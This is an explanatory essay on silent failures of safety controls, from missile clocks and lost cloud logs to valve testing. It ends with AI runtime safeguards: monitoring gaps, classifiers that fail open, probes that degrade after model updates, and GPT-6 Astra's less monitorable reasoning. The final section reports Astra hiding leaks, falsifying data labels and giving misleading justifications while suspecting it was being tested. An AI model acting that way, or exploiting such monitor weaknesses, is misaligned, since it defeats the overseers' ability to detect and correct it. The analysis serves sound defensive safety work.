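Equifax could reconstruct what the attackers did because the attackers had not erased the logs, the records that computers keep of events such as sign-ins and commands. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' logs, and no attacker was involved.

Small programs called monitoring agents collect log data on Microsoft's servers and upload it to a central platform. According to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a bug made some of these agents malfunction during uploads from about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. This left logs partly incomplete for several services, including Entra, which manages identities and sign-ins, and Sentinel, which collects security information and raises alerts. According to the customer notice quoted by Business Insider, the problem affected only log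 collection and did not interrupt any customer-facing service. Customers could therefore keep working normally while the records of activity in their accounts were incomplete.

A repair to another part of the system appears to have triggered the failure. Heimdal Security, a vendor, says engineers were addressing a bug in the log collection service when they exposed an unrelated bug in the agents. It cites Microsoft's incident report and João Ferreira, an outside Microsoft specialist who published the report. CISO2CISO, a site that reposts security news, says instead that the engineers introduced the bug. If Heimdal's account is right, the agents already contained the fault, which did no harm until a program they depended on changed. Microsoft executive John Sheehan told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had mitigated the problem by rolling back a service change, which is compatible with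 either account.

Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September, within three days, but took about two more weeks to introduce a workaround, which was to restart the agents or servers periodically so that log collection would resume. As with the Patriot, restarting restored the function for a time but did not remove the cause, and here it was only partly effective. The customer notice dates the incident from 2 to 19 September, but CISO2CISO reports that some services had problems until 3 October.

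Repairing the agents did not restore all the missing records. When a technician replaces a dead gas detector, the building is protected again, and the unprotected period no longer matters if no gas leaked. But a gap in a log can matter months later, when an investigator wants to know who signed in on a particular day. Microsoft said the incident was not related to any security compromise, and Business Insider reported no evidence of attacks stemming from it. This is some reassurance about the cause of the fault, but weaker evidence that nobody broke into a customer's account in those weeks, because some of the records that would have shown an intrusion are missing.

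### Duration, discovery and identical copies

| Case | What changed | Time without full protection | How people discovered it | Whether identical copies failed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran | Clock error grew with time since the last restart | At least 80 hours | Israeli recordings showed the drift two weeks earlier; the failure at Dhahran became clear after the Scud hit | Only if crews had restarted them at about the same time |
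| Equifax | Certificate expired | About 12 to 18 months | Routine check, then renewal of the certificate | Many did: 67 web applications could not generate alerts |
| Microsoft's logs | A related service changed | 17 days to a month | Microsoft detected it within three days | Some did: the bug affected a subset of agents |

How long each lapse lasted had little to do with how hard the fault was to fix. A Patriot crew could have removed the clock error in 90 seconds, and renewing a certificate is routine. Microsoft found its fault much sooner than Equifax did but had more trouble fixing it. Almost all of Equifax's delay came before anyone acted on the missing certificate.

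Identical copies of software are normally subject to common-cause failure. They fail at the same moment if they meet the same conditions, whereas two valves of one design can corrode at different speeds. Dhahran had six Patriot batteries. If they all ran the same software and had started together, they would all have lost the ability to track Scuds within the same hour. Staggered restarts would have kept some of them accurate at any given time. Staggering certificate expiry dates would similarly keep one forgotten renewal from blinding every device at once.

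Only some of Microsoft's agents failed, probably because conditions are rarely the same everywhere. Partial failures can be harder to notice than total ones. If every agent had failed, the central platform would have received no logs, and customers would have seen empty screens. Because some agents were still uploading, logs kept arriving and looked plausible.

In each of these cases, the function worked until something changed, so an engineer could in principle find the fault by comparing the system's behaviour before and after the change. That method fails for a function that never worked, such as the unconnected emergency button at Buncefield, because the engineer has no earlier working state to compare with.

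## How can a silent failure be found before it matters?

The only way to discover that the emergency button at Buncefield was not connected was to press it and see whether the valves closed, which would have interrupted the depot's work. Most safety controls are similarly hard to check. Testing the whole protective function disrupts operations, so it is rarely done, and checks that run every second usually test very little of it.

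### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a component is running, and its absence raises an alarm. A watchdog timer does a similar job inside a computer by counting down to zero unless the program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer or switches its outputs to a safe state. These methods catch crashes, power failures and broken network links within seconds or minutes.

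Heartbeat signals do not show whether a running component still does its job. The Patriot computer at Dhahran was running throughout, so a heartbeat would have given no warning of the clock error. Equifax's inspection device kept passing traffic after its certificate expired and could probably have kept sending a heartbeat too.

The signal is more informative if it depends on the system doing its work. For example, a program can reset its watchdog only after it has read every sensor and updated every output. A platform that collects logs can check for a known test record from each agent every minute, which would show that the agent is running and that its records are arriving.

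### Built-in diagnostics

Diagnostics check a component's internal condition, such as its supply voltage, its memory or whether its signal is within the normal range. Their main benefit is that they find faults quickly. A fault that diagnostics report at once and a technician repairs within three days is much shorter than one found only by a yearly test, which lasts about six months on average.

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) treats faults found by diagnostics as a minor source of unreliability, provided that someone restores the device promptly or the process goes to a safe state. A fault whose alarm goes unaddressed for six months does not meet this condition.

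Diagnostics work better on electronics than on valves. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that most shutdown valves stay open in normal operation, and that diagnostics can reveal almost nothing about a valve in that position. Diagnostics can't distinguish a seized stem from a free one until something tries to move it.

### Comparing sensors

If three level transmitters on one tank read 61, 62 and 48 percent, the one reading 48 is probably wrong. A computer can compare the readings continuously without disturbing the plant, and can detect slow drift in a sensor whose electronics are working properly. With only two transmitters, a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which transmitter has it.

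Comparing sensors works only if the quantity they measure varies in normal operation, as level and pressure do. It can't distinguish a poisoned gas detector from a working one in clean air, because both read zero. Comparison also fails if the sensors go wrong together, for instance because a technician calibrated them all against the same faulty reference. A different kind of measurement, such as the filling data that could have exposed Buncefield's stuck gauge, is therefore a better check than another identical sensor.

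### Moving a valve part of the way

Fully closing a shutdown valve usually stops production, so a partial stroke test moves the valve only about 10 to 20 percent of the way and then returns it. This shows whether the valve is stuck, usually without disturbing the process.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that technicians can test fully only when the plant shuts down, every four years. The table uses illustrative failure rates to show how much each type of fault contributes to the valve's average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), with and without a partial stroke test every three months.

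| Fault | Faults per year | Revealed by a partial stroke? | PFDavg without partial tests | PFDavg with partial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot valve fails to vent the air | 0.005 | Yes | 0.010 | 0.0006 |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Other, unknown faults | 0.006 | No | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.016 | 56 percent | 0.032 | 0.015 |

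The partial test reveals 0.009 of the 0.016 faults a year, or 56 percent. Those faults stay hidden for about six weeks on average instead of two years, and PFDavg falls by more than half. The faults that only the full test can find account for 93 percent of the remaining risk. HSE notes that even an hourly partial test would leave PFDavg at 0.014. Most of that 0.014 comes from the "unknown" faults, so the result depends heavily on a guess.

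A company can keep this improvement as added safety, or it can save money by running full tests less often. By the same arithmetic, the valve with partial tests could go almost nine years between full tests before PFDavg returned to 0.032. But if the partial test revealed only 30 percent of the faults, PFDavg with that longer interval would be 0.050, which is worse than with a full test every four years and no partial tests.

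The estimate of test coverage therefore matters a great deal. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate it from the types of fault. In their teaching example, 40 percent of hidden faults are failures to close, 40 percent are slow operation and 20 percent are leaks through the closed valve. These shares come from an industry database and expert judgement. Experts then judge that a partial stroke would reveal every valve that does not start to move, 70 percent of those that travel too slowly, and none of those that leak or stop short of the end. This gives an estimated coverage of 65 percent.

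The calculation then accounts for doubts about the test itself, using ten questions. The questions include whether instruments measure how far the stem actually moves and whether anyone regularly checks the test equipment. The example scores 0.89, which lowers the coverage to about 58 percent.

Other estimates are similar, but they do not all describe the same test. An analysis in Process Industry Informer gives 60 percent for a partial stroke, 70 percent when a full stroke follows it, and 90 percent after a further full stroke under operating conditions. The consultancy exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing* gives an example in which a full stroke alone reveals 60 percent. It also notes that the full test's coverage changes once partial tests have found the stuck stems, so adding the two percentages counts some faults twice.

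None of these percentages comes from an experiment in which someone planted known faults and counted how many the test found. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) bases its failure rates on field data but uses a partly qualitative method to estimate test coverage. A company can check its own estimate by recording what its full tests find. If full tests keep finding stuck valves that passed a partial test a few weeks earlier, the partial test catches fewer faults than the company assumed.

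A valve can also pass a test when it is close to failing. According to Chemical Processing, the force an actuator can supply and the force a valve needs both change in service, so the margin between them can shrink. A technician who sees only that the valve moved cannot tell how much margin is left. An industry working group has sorted partial stroke tests into four levels, and the lowest uses no instruments.

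### Testing from the sensor to the final action

A test of the whole loop, which Watson Grinding lacked, can reveal a missing connection between working parts. Lundteigen and Rausand say in *Testing and Maintenance* that plants often split this test for practical reasons, checking all the pressure transmitters in one campaign and all the emergency shutdown valves in another. Every part can then pass even if the signal never reaches the valve. Hauge and Lundteigen advise companies to count a component as tested only if it took part in the test, and to test the rest separately.

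Redundancy can hide faults even in a full test. HSE lists redundant channels among the things that test methods fail to cover. If either of two valves can stop the gas, a test that closes both and checks for flow will pass even if one is stuck open. The tester has to check each valve separately, although the opposed coils on the Deepwater Horizon would have passed that kind of test.

Even a good full test does not reproduce an emergency. Operators will not fill a building with gas to test a detector, and a valve that closes against still air in a stopped plant may not close against a full flow. In the Process Industry Informer figures, testing under operating conditions adds 20 percentage points of coverage, twice as much as the first full stroke adds.

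Such tests also carry risks. Stopping and restarting a plant is hazardous, and *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* warns that interrupting normal operation more often may raise the overall risk.

### Learning from real demands

*Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) examines whether real demands could replace some scheduled tests. It concentrates on equipment that often operates when a failure would not be dangerous. One example is the pipe ram in a blowout preventer, which seals around the drillpipe in an emergency. Drillers also use the ram to hang the pipe, and each such use shows that it can move and grip, but not that it can hold back oil and gas without leaking.

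Demands are also less useful than tests at the same average frequency because they come at irregular times. If they arrive at random, PFDavg is approximately the failure rate multiplied by the average time between demands, or about twice its value with regular tests. For the earlier example valve, one random demand a year would give a PFDavg of about 0.017, compared with 0.0088 for a yearly test. Jin and colleagues suggest that the company run a test whenever a set maximum time passes without a demand.

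Someone also has to inspect the equipment after each demand. If a shutdown needs two of three pressure transmitters to agree, it can succeed even when the third is dead. Jin and colleagues calculate a PFDavg of 0.00068 for such a group with four demands a year and an inspection of every transmitter after each one. Once one transmitter has failed unnoticed, both others must work, and the probability of failure rises to about 0.021, roughly 30 times as high. Their calculation leaves out faults with a shared cause. If a tenth of the faults affected all three transmitters, the PFDavg would be about 0.0016 even with the inspections.

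Demands on a safety system need careful review when a person acted first. An operator who sees the pressure rising and closes a valve by hand may prevent an accident but leave the automatic system untested. The event shows that the valve can close, but it doesn't show whether the sensor or the logic works. At Salem, a manual trip hid the failure of the automatic one. A useful review therefore records when the process crossed its limit, when the automatic signal was sent, when the device moved and which command moved it.

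Jin and colleagues had seen little evidence that companies recorded demands systematically, although the standards expect them to monitor demand rates. These records matter most for controls that face frequent demands, because it may not be possible to test those controls often enough. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that one safety function in a flare system, which burns off excess gas, would need about 36 proof tests a year if it faced 20 demands a year. If the company tolerated only a tenth as many accidents, the function would need 359. They recommend counting successful responses as evidence that the control works, alongside regular tests, and call for an industry guideline on how to do this.

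### Keeping track of controls that are out of service

These methods help only if someone acts on the result and puts the control back into service afterwards. For bypasses, Hauge and Lundteigen recommend written instructions for setting and removing each one, a check that it has been removed, a log of its status, and a routine for telling the next shift. Someone would find an unrecorded bypass, such as a taped-down button, only by walking round the plant and comparing the equipment with the log.

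A register also lets a company enforce a limit on how long a control is out of service. Safety calculations often assume such a limit, and Hauge and Lundteigen want companies to pass these assumptions on to the people who run the plant. If bypasses may add no more than 0.001 to a valve's PFDavg, the valve can be in bypass for about nine hours a year. US nuclear plants have binding limits of this type in their operating licences. Operators must shut the reactor down if they cannot restore certain equipment within a stated time.

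When a repair takes longer than planned, Hauge and Lundteigen call for compensating measures, such as posting a person with a portable gas detector where the fixed one has failed. These measures can lapse too, so the register needs to include them.

After maintenance, a second person can check that the control works again. If one test in 100 leaves the valve disabled, as in the earlier example, a check that catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would reduce their contribution to PFDavg from 0.01 to 0.001. The check is more useful if the second person knows something the first does not, or at least looks separately. At Buncefield, nobody on the site knew what the padlock on the switch was for, so a second signature would probably have added nothing. An instruction to lift the weight and confirm the alarm would have worked even if the person following it knew nothing about the padlock.

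Counts of overdue tests are easy to collect and show when upkeep is slipping, but they don't measure the quality of the tests that were done. Hauge and Lundteigen also count the hidden faults revealed by tests and demands, and compare them with the number assumed in the design. At a plant with 500 smoke detectors and an assumed rate of one failure per million hours for each detector, staff should find about four faults a year. If they find more, Hauge and Lundteigen advise looking for the cause and considering more frequent tests.

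Such a target needs to allow for chance. If the assumed rate were exactly right, the plant would still find five or more faults in about 44 percent of years. Eight or more would be better evidence of a problem, since chance alone would produce that many in only about one year in 13. A year with no faults could also be a sign of trouble, because the tests may have become superficial.

Companies still need considerable manual effort to extract and interpret the data from various systems, according to SINTEF's *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector*, written at the end of a project on automating this work.

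### Leading indicators

Most managers never see a bypass register, only a few summary figures. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) is a guide to choosing those figures. It distinguishes leading indicators, which come from routine checks on whether people carry out essential tasks as intended, from lagging indicators, which record cases where a control did not achieve its purpose, even if no damage resulted. For a gas-detection loop, the leading indicator could be the share of full tests completed on time and passed, and the lagging indicator could be the number of leaks that people smelled before a detector responded.

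HSE recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for every critical set of controls, which it calls dual assurance. Each can be used to check the other. If tests are all on time and passing but people keep smelling gas first, the tests are probably missing something. HSE says these indicators are needed between audits because audits may be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration, or may check that a procedure exists without checking that it works.

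The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, first issued in 2010, sorts indicators for refineries and chemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover larger and smaller releases of hazardous material. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure rise that opens a relief valve, and Tier 4 covers the state of maintenance, including overdue inspections. Tier 4 is the most relevant to silent failures because its indicators can change when nothing else has gone wrong.

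It is much less certain whether such indicators predict major accidents. Companies told HSE that indicators had given them more assurance and helped them avoid discovering weaknesses through costly incidents, but this does not show that these companies had fewer accidents than others.

A proper comparison would need a very large number of plants. Suppose 100 plants with the example valve test it every year and another 100 test it every five years. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.9 in the first group and 4.3 in the second. But the second group would still have about a one-in-five chance of having two or fewer, and the first would have a similar chance of having two or more. Researchers can count small leaks instead, which are more common, but a small leak may have little to do with whether an emergency valve works.

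An indicator is best justified when it measures the control directly. If twice as many valves fail the same test at the same interval, those valves give the plant about half the protection, and this can be established without accident statistics. Figures such as the number of audits completed or hours of training are less closely tied to protection. Any of these figures can also mislead once managers' bonuses depend on it, because the easiest way to reduce a count of overdue tests is to change their due dates.

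### When testing does harm

A test can take the control out of service. According to Process Industry Informer, a shutdown valve is unavailable even during a partial stroke test. Some tests use a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from closing fully, and a technician who forgets to remove the stop creates a silent failure.

If each test disables the valve for d hours while the plant runs, the formula for a perfect test gains a second term:

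PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 + d/τ

Here λ is the rate of silent failures and τ is the test interval, as before. Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when:

τ = √(2d/λ)

For an eight-hour test and a failure rate of 2 per million hours, this gives the interval of about four months mentioned earlier. A two-hour test would shorten the best interval to about two months and halve the lowest PFDavg, from 0.0057 to 0.0028. Quicker tests therefore improve protection as well as saving labour.

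Tests can also damage or misadjust what they test, as happened with the lever on the Buncefield switch. In this formula, a fixed chance that a test leaves the valve disabled adds the same amount to the risk however often the valve is tested. Checking the valve after each test reduces that part of the risk, but testing less often does not. Wear is a better reason to test less often. Lundteigen and colleagues think the near-daily tests in their flare example would most likely make the devices less reliable.

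### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor can fail silently too, and so can anything that watches it, but the chain of monitors can be short. Suppose that a monitor reveals every fault in the example valve within a day, that it fails at the same rate as the valve, and that technicians test both once a year. A valve fault then stays hidden for long only if the monitor failed first, which adds only about 0.00005 to PFDavg, so a second monitor watching the first would reduce PFDavg very little.

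That result requires the valve and the monitor to fail independently. If a tenth of faults disabled both, those shared faults would add about 0.0009. An independent monitor needs its own power supply and, ideally, a different design and technician. Fail-safe design also helps by making the monitor's failure obvious. For example, the valve can be designed to stay open only while it receives a signal from the monitor. Like other fail-safe designs, this causes more unwanted shutdowns.

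In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow made the broader objection that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. He argued that added safety devices can make this worse because they add parts and connections. One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The metal came from a part that the designers had added for safety.

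Partial stroke equipment is a small-scale example of this. Rausand and Lundteigen list extra wear, unwanted closures and new causes of dangerous failure among its possible drawbacks. A faulty position indicator could show that the valve had moved when it had not. In HSE's example, however, the equipment would have to cause about 0.008 new hidden faults a year to cancel the benefit of the partial tests, more than half the valve's original rate. The extra complexity is probably worth accepting here. But the calculation covers only faults that someone has anticipated, so it leaves out the unexpected combinations that mainly concerned Perrow.

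His argument is strongest when a new device can act on the process or shares parts with existing controls. A device that only records data adds fewer ways for things to go wrong than one that can close valves, although people may still come to rely on it too much.

### Removing the hazard

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz proposed removing hazards instead of guarding them, to avoid some of these problems. In 1974 an escape of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that the industry should ask why plants held so much dangerous material, and summed this up as "what you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. It includes keeping smaller stocks, using less dangerous substances, and running processes at lower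 temperatures and pressures.

Removing a hazard removes the need for detectors, tests and bypass registers to control it. If the coating booths at Watson Grinding had drawn on a much smaller supply of propylene, the same bad hose would have released less gas, even with the detectors disconnected.

Inherently safer design also needs some upkeep, because a company that starts with a small stock of a hazardous material may let it grow. The design can also shift a risk rather than remove it. For example, a site with smaller tanks needs more deliveries, and at each one someone has to connect a hose that may leak. Sometimes the hazard is the product itself. A fuel depot has to store petrol, so it still needs a working high-level switch.

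## Which AI safeguards need upkeep, and how do they degrade?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for instance by editing a database or sending email. A company that wants an agent to tidy its customer database has to let it change the records, just as a fuel depot has to store petrol. The company therefore depends on runtime safeguards, which check, limit or record what an AI system does while it operates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes safeguards that detect and contain a model's harmful actions as a second layer of defence, behind training the model to behave well.

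### One request and nine safeguards

Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete the records of customers who left more than seven years ago and to email a summary to an auditor. The table follows this request through nine safeguards. A real system may have only some of them, or use them in a different order.

| Safeguard | What it does with the request | What it needs to keep working |
|---|---|---|
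| Input classifier | A small model reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful | Training examples that resemble current requests, and a current policy |
| Permission check | Compares each proposed action, such as a deletion, with what the agent may do | Current permissions, valid credentials, and no other path to the database |
| Network restriction | Lets the agent reach the mail server but not other outside addresses | A current list of allowed addresses, applied to every connection |
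| Activation probe | Reads the model's internal state for signs of, say, a harmful request | A model whose internal state still looks as it did when developers trained the probe |
| Model-based reviewer | A second language model judges whether the agent's reasoning and actions fit the request | Enough time to finish, and reasoning that reveals something |
| Output classifier | Checks the summary for private data before it goes out | The same as the input classifier |
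| Log | Records the request, the actions and the verdicts | Working collection software and enough storage |
| Alert | Tells someone about a flagged action | A current address and working software at the other end |
| Human response | Someone stops the agent or restores the records | Time, evidence and authority to act |

Several of these safeguards can be combined in one procedure. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which software intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it, or returns feedback so that the agent can correct it. If the agent uses up its attempts, the software blocks the action permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

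Even a simple permission check depends on several things staying current. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects an action if its signature is invalid, its mission has expired or the registry returns an error. These faults stop the robot, but it keeps running if an administrator forgets to withdraw an old permission.

The activation probe is the safeguard most closely tied to one model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total is high. The weights are useful only while the numbers mean what they meant when the probe was trained. A classifier that reads text can often work with a different model, but it has no access to the model's activations.

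### Two meanings of "silent failure"

AI researchers often use "silent failure" for a confident wrong output that comes with no error message. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke a safety requirement in 31 and gave no sign of trouble. A separate monitor, which checked the detector's output against a written rule, caught 29 of the 31. In the other two, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that mistake. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), whose author heads a company in this field, uses the term similarly for robots that act confidently on a wrong picture of their surroundings.

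In the driving example, a reliability engineer would call it a silent failure if the monitor stopped checking the detector and nobody noticed. The two meanings overlap when the safeguard is an AI model. A classifier that confidently passes a dangerous request has made an error, but every classifier misses some dangerous requests. It has failed silently in the engineer's sense if it starts to miss many more than before and nobody notices.

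A runtime safeguard can fail in five main ways. Some requests may never reach it, or it may time out and let them through. It may flag a problem that no one learns about. The model or the traffic may change so that the safeguard no longer recognises what it should, or its policy and threshold may go out of date.

### Requests that never reach the safeguard

Developers send requests to OpenAI's models through interfaces called APIs. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers, a monitor reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that they have misread instructions in consequential matters, such as deleting data. For the models it covers, the protection depends on how the developer's program sends its requests:

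| Route | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can the monitor stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with any of three features that let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of those features | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

OpenAI publishes these limits, so a careful developer can plan around them. But if a programmer moves an application to the Chat Completions API so that it works with older software, the agent could keep producing the same results, and nothing in its answers would show that this monitoring had stopped.

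Gaps in coverage also limit what a better monitor can achieve. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions it examines, but a fifth of all harmful actions take an unmonitored route. It then catches 72 percent overall. Improving the monitor to 95 percent would raise the total to 76 percent, while covering every route with the original monitor would raise it to 90 percent.

A spelling mistake can have the same effect as an uncovered route. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of how to audit agents, describes software that would silently skip a checker if someone mistyped a server name in the checker's settings. The audit could then record a failure as a pass. None of the study's 76 checkers had this fault, and the software now tests for it.

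If a safeguard crashes and the system carries on without it, commands can also go unchecked. *AuthGuard-R* therefore puts the permission check on the only path to the robot's motors, so the model's commands cannot reach them when the check is down.

### Safeguards that run out of time

A safeguard that reviews each action adds delay, so engineers usually set a time limit and decide what happens when it runs out. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), high-risk actions fail closed, meaning the system blocks them. Lower-risk actions may fail open and go ahead, but the system must log them and refer them for review. If timeouts keep happening, the whole system switches to a restricted mode, which also makes the problem visible.

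Failing closed has its own dangers for a machine that is already moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a safety layer for robots. If the layer crashes, all actions stop, which the paper acknowledges could cause failures when timing matters. *AuthGuard-R* deals with this by approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or releasing dangerous force.

A safeguard can also fail open because of how other software handles its reply. If the safeguard is a reasoning model, its hidden reasoning and its answer both count towards a length limit, measured in word fragments called tokens. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that under a tight limit such a model can use all its tokens on reasoning and return nothing. The surrounding software then assigns the empty reply a default score. If that default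 means "safe", the request goes through unexamined.

With a limit of 16 tokens, three models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. Half of o3's scores were valid at 46 tokens for simple, harmless requests, but harmful requests with added attack text needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. Leong's comparison does not separate the effects of harmfulness, length and the added text. Even so, an engineer who tested a limit of 80 tokens on simple requests would see mostly valid scores, while the monitor would return no valid score for more than half of the harmful requests with attack text.

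The remedy is to treat an empty or late reply as a failure of the safeguard. For example, *No Task Fails Every Time* records a check as failed if it times out.

### Findings that reach nobody

OpenAI's monitor works alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so the agent may delete the records before the monitor raises a flag. How useful the flag is then depends on how quickly someone responds.

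For each alert, OpenAI sends a message containing only an identification number to a web address that the developer has set up. The developer's software has to acknowledge the message and then fetch the details using a key with the right permission. If the developer abandons the address or replaces the key with one that lacks the permission, alerts stop reaching anyone, while the agent and the monitor both keep running normally.

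Even when an alert arrives, the developer may learn little from it. An alert that OpenAI registered a block does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions, and some alerts give no reason for the flag. OpenAI also warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history, so the developer needs separate records. Those records can also have gaps, as Microsoft's customers found in 2024.

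Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review, the last step, can become nominal. An organisation may keep a reviewer but not give that person the time, evidence or authority to overrule the system. The article is a perspective piece and does not measure how often this happens. Such a decline is plausible because a reviewer who approves everything without checking produces the same paperwork as one who checks everything and finds no problems.

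### Probes after a model update

A safeguard can examine every request, answer on time, deliver its findings and still judge wrongly. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that a safeguard ran, and notes that the safeguard can still make errors. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for controlling agents' use of tools, denies every tool call if its safety model is unavailable. That rule does not catch a model that returns a well-formed but wrong probability, so the design also checks each model's calibration at start-up.

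The best evidence on how model updates affect safeguards concerns activation probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two small open models, then retested the unchanged probes after updating the models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, or requests that the model should refuse. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. The fine-tuning used either LoRA, which adds a small set of trained weights, or QLoRA, which does the same to a quantized model.

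Duan measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1,440 | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
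| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

A small drop in AUC can hide a larger drop in the share of harmful requests a probe catches. Across all the updates, the median AUC of the probes for harmful requests fell by 0.024. But when Duan allowed them to flag 1 percent of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The table's percentages do not predict how often a company's probes would fail. Duan tested each kind of probe at six depths in the model and with five samples of training data, so many of the results are closely related. A company would presumably choose the depth that worked best. Private-data probes accounted for almost half of the large drops, partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled private data.

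*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning damaged probes much more than quantization did. On another small model, the AUC of ordinary probes fell by about 0.08 to 0.10 after fine-tuning on refusals. Those probes used the same set of test requests as Duan's refusal probes, which had been the most stable of the four kinds. A probe that stays accurate after an update to one model may therefore not stay accurate after a similar update to another.

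Fine-tuning seems mostly to move the information a probe needs rather than destroy it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labelled examples. Engineers run the same prompts through the old and new models, work out how the activations have shifted, and convert the new activations back before passing them to the old probe. In a further test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though by a lenient standard, which counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. The private-data probes, however, returned to about their original level. This method also requires the company to have kept the old model.

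Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much sharper drop in the performance of a classifier that detects toxic comments from a model's internal summary of each text. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. However, they simulated a model update by adding noise to the summaries instead of testing a real one. They say the noise turns each summary by about one degree, but by their own formula for random noise, that amount in each of 896 dimensions would turn it by about 30 degrees. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real updates.

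Their more useful finding is that the classifier's average confidence was still 73 percent, down from 85, when its accuracy had fallen to 52 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. An engineer who watched only the confidence would have had little reason to suspect that the classifier had stopped working.

### Less written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

A new model can also give a reviewer less to read. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI uses this text to detect misbehaviour and notes that the method depends on the reasoning staying informative and legible. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors given only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors given the reasoning.

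On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model carries out a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI compares the monitor's answer with the known truth. In one type of test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the model's answer. These tests did not encourage the models to hide anything.

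A monitor that saw only the reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. So did a monitor that saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. Most of the gap in the reasoning-only results arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence, and more often wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, except in two sets of tests, where Astra justified answers influenced by the researchers' change with reasons that sounded independent of it.

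Astra may write less because it needs less written reasoning to solve a problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that without written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was under 4 minutes.

A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on the other model, but some of this improvement is doubtful. In one set of tests, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra's attempts to hide them were more conspicuous.

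Astra's monitor could lose effectiveness while still running on every request and passing every heartbeat check, much as Equifax's security tools kept running when they could no longer read the traffic. Unlike Equifax, OpenAI looked for the loss and published it.

The decline also makes reassuring monitoring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor detected less of its misbehaviour. A test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, avoided this problem by counting false data labels directly. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. But Astra often remarked that it might be in a test, and Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

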